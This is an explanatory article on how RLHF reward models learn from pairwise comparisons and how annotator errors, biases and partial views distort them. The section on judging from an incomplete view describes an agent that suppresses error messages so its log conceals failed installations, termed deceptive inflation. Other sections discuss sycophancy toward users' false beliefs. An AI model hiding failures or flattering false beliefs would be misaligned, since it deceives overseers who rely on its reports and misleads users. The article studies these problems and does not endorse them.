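# Correcting Learned Reward Models with Annotators' Explanations, and How Annotator Errors Enter the Objective

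## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs roughly as a person would. Developers use one when nobody can write the goal as a formula, such as answering a question helpfully or moving a robot arm carefully. They show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better, fit the reward model to those choices, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues called it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

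Annotators are the people who judge outputs, a comparison is a record of one output they preferred and one they rejected, and the policy is the system being trained. The policy learns what annotators want only through the reward model, which is trained only on comparisons. A comparison does not show why the annotator preferred one output or whether the annotator judged well.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

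The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the game score or any other built-in reward. Contractors watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was dropped. The researchers fitted a neural network reward function to the choices collected so far, trained the policy against its current version, and sent new clips of the policy to the contractors.

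The reward model was used to save human time, because a policy of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than a person can grade. With the model grading in the person's place, between thirty minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

For a language model, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that some interfaces offer a thumbs up or down and others a graded scale, such as the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude. Almost everyone then reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which usually discards the strength of the preference. The resulting label reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length all at once, as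 well as the annotator's culture and the design of the interface.

Developers can use a trained reward model in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters step by step so that its outputs score higher on average, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the initial model. Best-of-N sampling leaves the parameters unchanged. In the procedure described by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the policy generates N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and developers keep only the highest-scoring one.

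The developers who train a policy may be far removed from the annotators whose comparisons trained its reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. Any annotator misunderstanding that the reward model learned passes to the policy, whose developers never saw the comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

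To learn from choices, the reward model needs some assumption about how rewards produce them. Nearly all work on the subject uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before there were reward models. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. At a margin of 0 the choice is a coin toss; at 1 the chance of choosing A is 0.73, at 2 it is 0.88, and at 4 it is 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. As with Elo, only the gaps carry meaning. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and a score of 3.7 on its own says nothing about whether an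 answer is any good.

Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. For each comparison the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure adjusts the parameters of r to make the average of this over all comparisons as small as possible. If the reward model puts the chosen output 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the rejected output 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13. Confident disagreement with an annotator therefore costs a great deal, and the formula makes no exception for cases in which the annotator was the one who got it wrong.

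Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. They did this because people still make mistakes when one clip is obviously better, whereas in the plain formula the error rate falls towards zero as the difference in reward between the clips grows. With this assumption, the predicted probability of any choice never exceeds 0.95. The assumption covers only mistakes unrelated to what the clips show.

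### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model is typically a language model whose last layer, which predicted the next word, has been replaced. The new layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score, as Lambert shows in code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scoring a text takes one pass through the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry version as dominating current practice.

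A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes out its judgement. Given instructions, the prompt and both outputs, it writes its reasons and then a verdict such as "A" or "B". The probability it assigns to the verdict token can serve as a numerical reward, which is how *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the reward. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses a hybrid in which one model writes the reasoning and a second, scalar model scores the outputs with that reasoning as input. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is a language model trained with a generative reward model that compares every pair of outputs sampled for each prompt.

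Whether scalar or generative reward models are more accurate depends on the benchmark. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 93.8% accuracy on RewardBench for the strongest scalar model they tried, against 87.2% for their own, smaller generative model. On RM-Bench, which penalises reward models that respond to style over content, the scalar model scored 67.3% and the generative model 75.7%.

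A more accurate judge does not guarantee a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using some judges that reasoned before giving a verdict and others that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. These results call for caution because the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and the final ratings came from another learned model rather than human readers.

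Generative reward models give reasons for their verdicts, but this does not solve the problem of missing reasons, because they are usually trained only on whether the final verdict matches the annotator's. A model trained this way can pick the winner by length or style and write a justification to fit. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on that signal alone, its verdicts on human-labelled data improved from 72.8% to 74.9% correct, but its judgements on individual criteria, checked against references drawn from human feedback, got worse, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

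### Why a choice leaves the reason open

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be worked through by hand. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. Every training comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one.

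Suppose the reward model sees two features, size (1 for large, 0 for small) and colour (1 for red, 0 for blue), and computes

reward = a·size + c·colour.

The large red box has reward a + c and the small blue one has reward 0, so the margin is a + c. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the annotator's choice a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88. For a large blue box and a small red one, the margin is a − c, so reward models that made identical predictions in training now predict different probabilities.

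| Weights (a, c) | Rewarded feature | Chance of preferring large red to small blue | Chance of preferring large blue to small red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | size | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | colour | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | both equally | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three have the same loss, 0.13 per comparison. They also have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source, which show the same two kinds of box. Collecting a million more such comparisons would not help, because each one raises a and c by the same amount. The difference between a and c, which decides the new case, therefore keeps its initial value. The common practice of penalising large weights does not help either. Among weights that sum to 2, it selects (1, 1), which gives the two options in the new pair equal probability.

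A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues point out, and the boxes differ in two respects, so the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would resolve this, as would the annotator saying that size was the reason. The missing comparison is easy to identify when there are only two features, but answers from a language model differ in tone, length, layout, vocabulary, accuracy and much else, and nobody has a complete list. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most of the better answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may give more weight to detail or politeness on all prompts, including those where neither matters.

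### Early experiments on causal confusion

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) systematically studied how reward models pick up the wrong feature, a problem researchers had previously seen in scattered cases. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoon of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratching an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). Each task had a known true reward, which a program used to label the comparisons in place of human annotators, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. They fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons per task, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

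| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher), so poor optimisation was not to blame. The mechanism is clearest in Feeding. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training data, so "the distance to the mouth is small" and "the spoon is far along in this direction" were correlated. The reward model learned the second, and the policy carried the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. In Reacher, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. Removing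 such irrelevant features from the reward model's input drastically improved Reacher. It did not help in Feeding, because the true reward did depend on the misleading feature, but the model had learned the wrong relationship between them.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted the labels, for instance by flipping 10% of them at random. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

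These results show that a reward model can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still have learned a badly wrong reward. The networks were small and took short lists of robot measurements as input, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in language models. Later work calls the effect reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) defines it as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to reward models for language.

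### A misread judgement and an unsound one

In the main experiments of Tien and colleagues, every label agreed with the true reward, but the learned reward model was still wrong. Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental limitation of RLHF that a reward model can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data. They distinguish this from faults in the feedback itself, and give the example of a robot hand trained to grasp an object by annotators who watched it in two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, and the annotators mistakenly approved because this looked the same on screen as reaching for it.

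Both faults can occur in the box example. One annotator wants room for toys, correctly sees that the red box is larger, and picks it. If the reward model ends up with the weights (0, 2), it misrepresents a sound judgement. A second annotator also wants room for toys, but red boxes look bigger to her than they are, so she picks the red box whatever its size. The weights (0, 2) describe her choices accurately, but her judgement is unsound.

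The two annotators make identical choices on the original data, but they differ when comparing a large blue box with a small red one. The first picks the blue box, and further training shifts weight from colour to size. The second picks the red box, and further training reinforces the mistake. Even then, the mistake can't be identified from the second annotator's record, because someone who likes red boxes would leave the same one.

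*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. It models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward between the options, multiplied by how much attention the annotator paid, plus the annotator's default leaning towards one option. Any reward function can then fit the data perfectly, because the default can account for whatever part of the observed log-odds the reward doesn't explain. A bigger network or more comparisons of the same kind cannot determine which reward function is right. That requires information from outside the comparisons that restricts what the annotator's attention and defaults could have been.

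## What counts as an annotator error

The annotator who takes red boxes for large ones is mistaken only because she wants a large box, and the same choices would be right if she wanted a red one. To call a label an error, a developer needs a standard for which output is better and some reason to think her choice didn't meet it, and the comparison itself contains neither.

### Five causes of the same label

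Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether leftover antibiotics will help. Answer A is warm and suggests that they might. Answer B is curt and correctly explains that colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't kill. Of 100 annotators, 30 prefer A. Those 30 votes could have at least five different causes.

| Cause | How it produces 30 votes for A | A test that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
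| Random error: a mistake unrelated to the content of the outputs | 60 annotators clicked without reading, and half of them hit A | Ask the same people again, and many switch |
| Systematic error: a mistake that recurs whenever an output has a certain property | 30 found A more believable because of its warm tone | Rewrite A in a neutral tone, and they stop believing it |
| Missing information: a sensible choice given what the annotator knew or could see | 30 did not know that colds are viral | Tell them, and they switch |
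| Difference in values: an informed choice that follows other priorities | 30 knew that A was less accurate but thought comfort mattered more | Ask only which answer is more accurate, and they name B |
| Unclear instruction: annotators answer different questions | 30 took "better" to mean friendlier | Reword the question, and they switch |

The dataset records 70 votes to 30 in every case. With the last two causes, the annotators haven't made a mistake. Someone who ranks comfort above accuracy has reported her view correctly, and someone facing a vague question has answered a reasonable interpretation of it.

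These types of error are not always easy to separate. An annotator who lacks a fact will misjudge every output that depends on it, so missing information also produces a systematic pattern in the labels. The remedies still differ, because stating the fact corrects an annotator who lacked it but may not help one who was swayed by a warm tone and failed to apply a fact they already knew.

Facts and values can also be hard to separate. Barman, Lohse and de Regt point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that annotators may prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions, even when the simplification misleads. Deciding how much accuracy to give up for readability is a value judgment, but an annotator who doesn't notice the loss of accuracy has made a factual mistake.

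Tired or distressed annotators can introduce random or systematic errors. If strain affects people at different times and pushes their choices in no common direction, its effects average out over many labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who share stressful working conditions may shift their choices in the same direction, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. A majority vote among them would then repeat the bias. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect in preference data.

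### What the annotator is there to do

Whether the 30 votes for A are mistakes also depends on why the developers hired annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension: annotators apply the developers' own judgement to more cases than the developers have time for.
- Evidence: annotators help the developers find something out, which may be a fact about the world or what a community believes or prefers.
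- Authority: annotators act as a small legislature. Their decision gives the developers a reason to act because of whom the annotators represent, even if the developers disagree with it.

Applied to the antibiotics question, these roles give different verdicts.

| Role | Preferring A is a mistake if | What developers may do with the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | the developers would have chosen B | overrule it freely |
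| Evidence about a fact | the question was which answer is more accurate | weigh it against better evidence |
| Evidence about a community | the question was what most people would prefer, and most would prefer B | count it towards an estimate of opinion |
| Authority | the annotator misread the answers, or her reason falls outside any reasonable reading of the question | accept it, within limits |

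Developers have given annotators different roles without always saying so. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, so an unusual opinion could keep an applicant from being hired. Anthropic's researchers, in work published the same year, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, so unusual opinions became part of the data. Coyne reads OpenAI's project as extension and Anthropic's as evidence.

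The annotators' role also determines which quality checks make sense. High agreement is a good sign when annotators are reporting a fact or applying the developers' wishes. When they represent a divided public, developers should expect disagreement, and removing the dissenters damages the data.

If an instruction does not specify the annotators' role, they may each choose their own. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne notes could refer to company policy, the annotator's own view or community standards. He calls the resulting mixture of roles fragmentation and thinks it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, although he does not test this.

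Coyne's remedy is to split the judgement into parts and assign each part a role. Judging whether a medication dosage is correct requires evidence, while the developers should mostly decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. For the antibiotics question, an annotator could then be wrong about accuracy without being wrong about warmth. Coyne accepts that someone must still decide, in one of the same three roles, how much warmth should count against accuracy.

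### Confident tone and factual errors

When annotators judge factual accuracy, researchers can measure their mistakes by checking the answers themselves. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models for assertive answers, cautious answers and answers in no specified style. They hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, who marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers labelled a sample of the answers themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

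| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No direction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers ranked the three styles by error rate in the reverse of the correct order. They found the most errors in the cautious answers, which actually contained the fewest, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In the assertive answers, crowdworkers found errors at less than a tenth of the rate that researchers did.

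The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so the information was available to them. They may still have skipped the search when an answer sounded confident, in which case they would have lacked the information because of the answer's tone. The researchers labelled about 60 answers in each style and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these limitations don't easily explain a difference as large as that between 2.2% and 24.6%.

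In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another gave overall quality scores. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. The scorers were not necessarily mistaken, since a person might reasonably prefer a flawed answer to no answer. We can't tell from the overall scores whether they missed the errors or noticed them and gave them little weight.

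### Agreement with the user

The annotator bias that researchers have studied most closely in language models is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the annotators' choices.

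Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The regression did not account for whether the user was right, so some of this preference for agreement may have been justified.

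A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the persuasive answer as convincing as possible, the researchers had used a reward model to pick it from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

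These crowdworkers had no internet access because the researchers wanted to imitate supervision by non-experts. They also did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. They therefore seem to have chosen wrongly more because they lacked the information to see that a persuasive answer was wrong than because they liked flattery.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved from undeserved agreement. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

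| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where the user was right. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Even these choices are errors only under some annotator roles, since they may be accurate reports of what the voters like.

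The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items, and results from two other graders had the same overall direction. The moral column deserves more caution than the factual one because a language model classified the claims, and people with different values can disagree about which moral claims are invalid.

Sycophancy in a finished model is also weak evidence that annotators rewarded it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the data from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly the training examples aligned with it. Preference data scored higher than the example answers only for OLMo 3.

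### Disagreement without error

In many comparisons where annotators disagree, neither choice is wrong. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets by cause. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more from each dataset to test the categories. Annotators often disagreed about length, layout, matters of taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request.

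Preference labels tend to favour longer answers overall, but the researchers found that individual annotators frequently disagreed about how long an answer should be. It would therefore be a mistake to read the average as a bias that all annotators share. A dataset can favour longer answers because more of its annotators like detail, without any of them mistaking length for quality.

### Judging from an incomplete view

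Annotators can also reason well and still make errors if they see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI agent that installs software while the annotator reads a log of its work. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

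The annotator in their model compares the rewards she expects, given what she saw:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · (expected reward of A given its log − expected reward of B given its log)).

Here k is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the annotator picks the option she believes is better. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. If she considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely, she values it at −3. With k = 1, she prefers a hidden failure to a visible one with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If she could see everything, that probability would be σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. She would judge the visible failure better only if she were more than five-sixths sure that the silent log meant a hidden failure.

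Standard RLHF assumes that the annotator saw everything, so the reward it learns measures how good the work looks to her. Lang and colleagues study the case where each course of events always produces the same log. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults compared with the truly best one. Either it makes the annotator overestimate its work more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it gives up real value to stop her underestimating its work, which they call overjustification. In their example of overjustification, a suspicious annotator reads silence as a sign that the agent skipped an installation, so the agent prints long logs that she would rather not read.

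### Why choices alone cannot separate wants from errors

All of these measurements relied on something besides the annotators' choices, such as an expert's labels or a known reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. Their argument covers any attempt to infer what people want from how they behave, including from their choices between two outputs.

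1. What a person does results from a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all her biases and limitations. If π is her behaviour, then p(R) = π.
2. Observation reveals at most π. Assume the best case, in which the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.
3. Every reward function is compatible with π, because some planner turns it into π. The simplest such planner ignores R and always outputs π. Her behaviour therefore rules out no account of what she wants.
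4. Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, which here means the pair (p, R) that the shortest computer program can describe. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
5. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π. In one, she wants nothing and acts from blind habit. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and never errs.
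6. Reversing both the wants and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. For every pair (p, R), there is an equally good fit, of about the same complexity, in which she wants the opposite and consistently acts against it.
7. A sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.

So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd accounts over the sensible one. The choice model above illustrates the reversal in step 6, since the probability σ(k · (r(A) − r(B))) stays the same if k and all the rewards change sign. An annotator who usually picks the warm answer may therefore like warmth and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly.

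More varied comparisons would have helped with the red and blue boxes, but here the observer already knows every choice she would make, so further comparisons add no information.

The steps are not equally well supported. Step 3 is a short proof. Steps 4 to 6 assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived language could give any chosen pair a short description. Armstrong and Mindermann offer step 7 only as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. Even without step 7, simplicity would not distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

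### Assumptions and evidence that help

The result rules out inference from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not inference that adds modest assumptions. People constantly judge that others have made mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough. Assuming that k is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want, is enough to exclude the reversed annotator. Specifying that annotators should judge factual accuracy goes further, because anyone can then check their labels against the facts. Hosking and colleagues could count errors only because they had set such a standard.

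Lang and colleagues examine a stronger assumption, that developers know what an annotator believes when she reads a log. Developers can then include those beliefs when fitting the reward. Her choices then determine the reward up to a constant in the example with the overlong logs, but not in the one with the hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages.

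In four simulated tests where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, the corrected method chose the best action three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They knew their simulated annotator's beliefs exactly, which no developer can expect with a real person. They also prove that, when the annotator's choices would determine the reward if her beliefs were known exactly, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

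Another approach is to look at how a person reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, although the goals are opposite. Someone who could see her reasoning could tell which goal she had by whether she relied on her cards or on Bob's behaviour.

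An annotator's explanation can show developers part of how the annotator decided. "I chose A because it is kinder" and "I chose A because antibiotics cure colds" explain the same vote, but the first expresses a priority and the second a factual mistake. Developers who use explanations this way must also assume that annotators accurately describe how they decided, but people sometimes give fluent reasons for a choice they never made.

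## How labelling errors enter the reward model

Random errors in the labels mostly make a reward model less confident, whereas a systematic error can become part of the reward.

### Random errors shrink the reward margin

Suppose annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but slips such as misclicks reverse a fraction e of their choices, whatever the outputs contain. Let m be the true reward margin between outputs A and B. A label favours A if the annotator chose A and made no slip, or chose B and slipped, so

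P(label favours A) = (1 − e)·σ(m) + e·(1 − σ(m)) = e + (1 − 2e)·σ(m).

With enough data, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability P equals this frequency. The learned margin is then log(P / (1 − P)). The table shows the effect of slips in 20% of labels.

| True margin | P without slips | P with 20% slips | Learned margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
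| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 |

If slips reverse 20% of the labels, the learned reward margin between output A and a worse output can't exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, however much better A is. But the better output still gets the higher reward as long as slips reverse fewer than half of the labels.

These learned margins are slightly inconsistent. If A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C, the table gives a margin of 0.99 for each of those pairs and 1.32 for A against C. No single reward function can produce all three, because the first two add up to 1.98. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting reward function puts neighbouring outputs about 0.79 apart and still ranks them correctly.

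Random errors also make data less informative. For two outputs of nearly equal quality, a random error rate of e multiplies the information in each comparison by (1 − 2e)². Developers therefore need about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a 20% error rate, and about six times as many at 30%, to estimate the margin as precisely as they could with error-free labels.

An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers knew the true reward and drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. The square-root-logarithmic scaling trend they had found without noise persisted, with a slightly looser fit. They suggest that the noise averages out as the number of samples grows. This was a favourable test, because the loss function assumes exactly this kind of noise.

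### Systematic errors can reverse it

Now suppose that A corrects a user's false belief, B agrees with it, and A's true reward is higher by 1. Suppose also that every annotator unconsciously adds 1.5 to the reward of an output that agrees with the user. Annotators then see a margin of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and choose A with probability σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. Without this bias, the probability would be σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

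A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by learning a margin of −0.5. More data only makes the estimate of this wrong margin more precise. From 100 comparisons, a developer could estimate the share of votes for A to within about 10 percentage points. From 10,000, the estimate would be within about 1 point of 38%.

On pairs like this one, a reward model that has learned the bonus matches 62% of held-out labels from the same annotators, while one that has learned the true reward matches only 38%. A developer who picks the model with the higher held-out accuracy will therefore pick the one that has learned the bonus.

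The damage depends on how close the outputs are in quality. If A were better by 2, the bonus would cut the margin to 0.5 without reversing the ranking. The reward model can also apply the bonus to new prompts, including ones on which annotators would have judged correctly.

### Why a majority vote may not help

Developers often ask several annotators to judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. The table shows how often the majority's choice is wrong if five annotators judge independently.

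| Source of error | One annotator is wrong | A majority of five is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips | 20% | 6% |
| Agreement bonus of 1.5, true margin 2 | 38% | 28% |
| Agreement bonus of 1.5, true margin 1 | 62% | 72% |

Voting strengthens whichever choice most annotators favour. In the last row, it changes the learned margin from −0.5 to −0.95, so the reward model becomes more confident in the worse output.

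Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's analysis of annotators working under strain separates shared bias from influence between annotators. The strained annotators share a bias but don't influence one another. If they provide a fraction f of the labels and their chance of choosing A is higher by δ, the overall chance of choosing A rises by f·δ, however many people take part. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a learned margin of about 0.12.

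Correlation between annotators reduces the precision of the estimate. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent people. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

Labelling errors that cancel on average can still bias a reward model if developers select which comparisons to label. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses this problem for language models that judge outputs in place of people. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates them in casual conversation. These errors might balance over an ordinary mix of prompts. But if an algorithm selects mainly coding comparisons because it scores them as most informative, the errors no longer balance,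 and treating the judge's labels as human ones can move the learned reward away from what people want.

### An experiment with swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how random labelling errors affect reward models trained on real preference data, as part of a study of whether people and language-model judges notice when someone misreports their choice. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a randomly selected 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and left the 8,552 test comparisons unchanged.

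Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion, on each version. Wu repeated the training five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma to check that the results didn't depend on chance. The average reward margin on the test comparisons halved at an estimated 16.3% of swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

Accuracy fell much more slowly. The next table gives the results for DeBERTa.

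| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Test comparisons on which the verdict changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

At 10%, the reward model's ranking changed on about one comparison in nine, but accuracy barely moved because most of the changes cancelled out. About 6.1% of the rankings stopped matching the label, and about 5.2% started matching it. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

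Much of this follows from the formula for random errors. Random errors shrink the margin without changing its sign, so with unlimited data accuracy would stay the same until half the labels were wrong. DeBERTa's confidence scores also fit the formula, since the network became unsure instead of learning the opposite preference. As swaps increased to 50%, the share of test comparisons on which it was confident and correct fell from 39% to almost nothing, while the share on which it was confident and wrong did not rise.

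The halving points match the formula less closely. For a reward model that fits the label frequencies exactly, the formula gives a halving point of about 10% for a true margin of 4 and about 20% for a margin of 2, and it never gives one above 25%. The DeBERTa result falls within this range, but the Gemma result doesn't. Wu trained each network for a single pass over the data, so Gemma may not have fitted even the original labels exactly. Wu also estimated the halving points by drawing a curve through only five swap rates.

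#### Length and close comparisons

The corrupted reward models relied more on length. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between an output's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Wu also reports a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15. The two results are compatible because the scores had shrunk towards zero, but longer outputs still tended to score slightly higher.

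At a 50% error rate, the labels carry no information about which output annotators preferred, so they can't have taught the reward model to favour longer outputs. That tendency presumably came from the network's initial weights or from chance patterns in the data.

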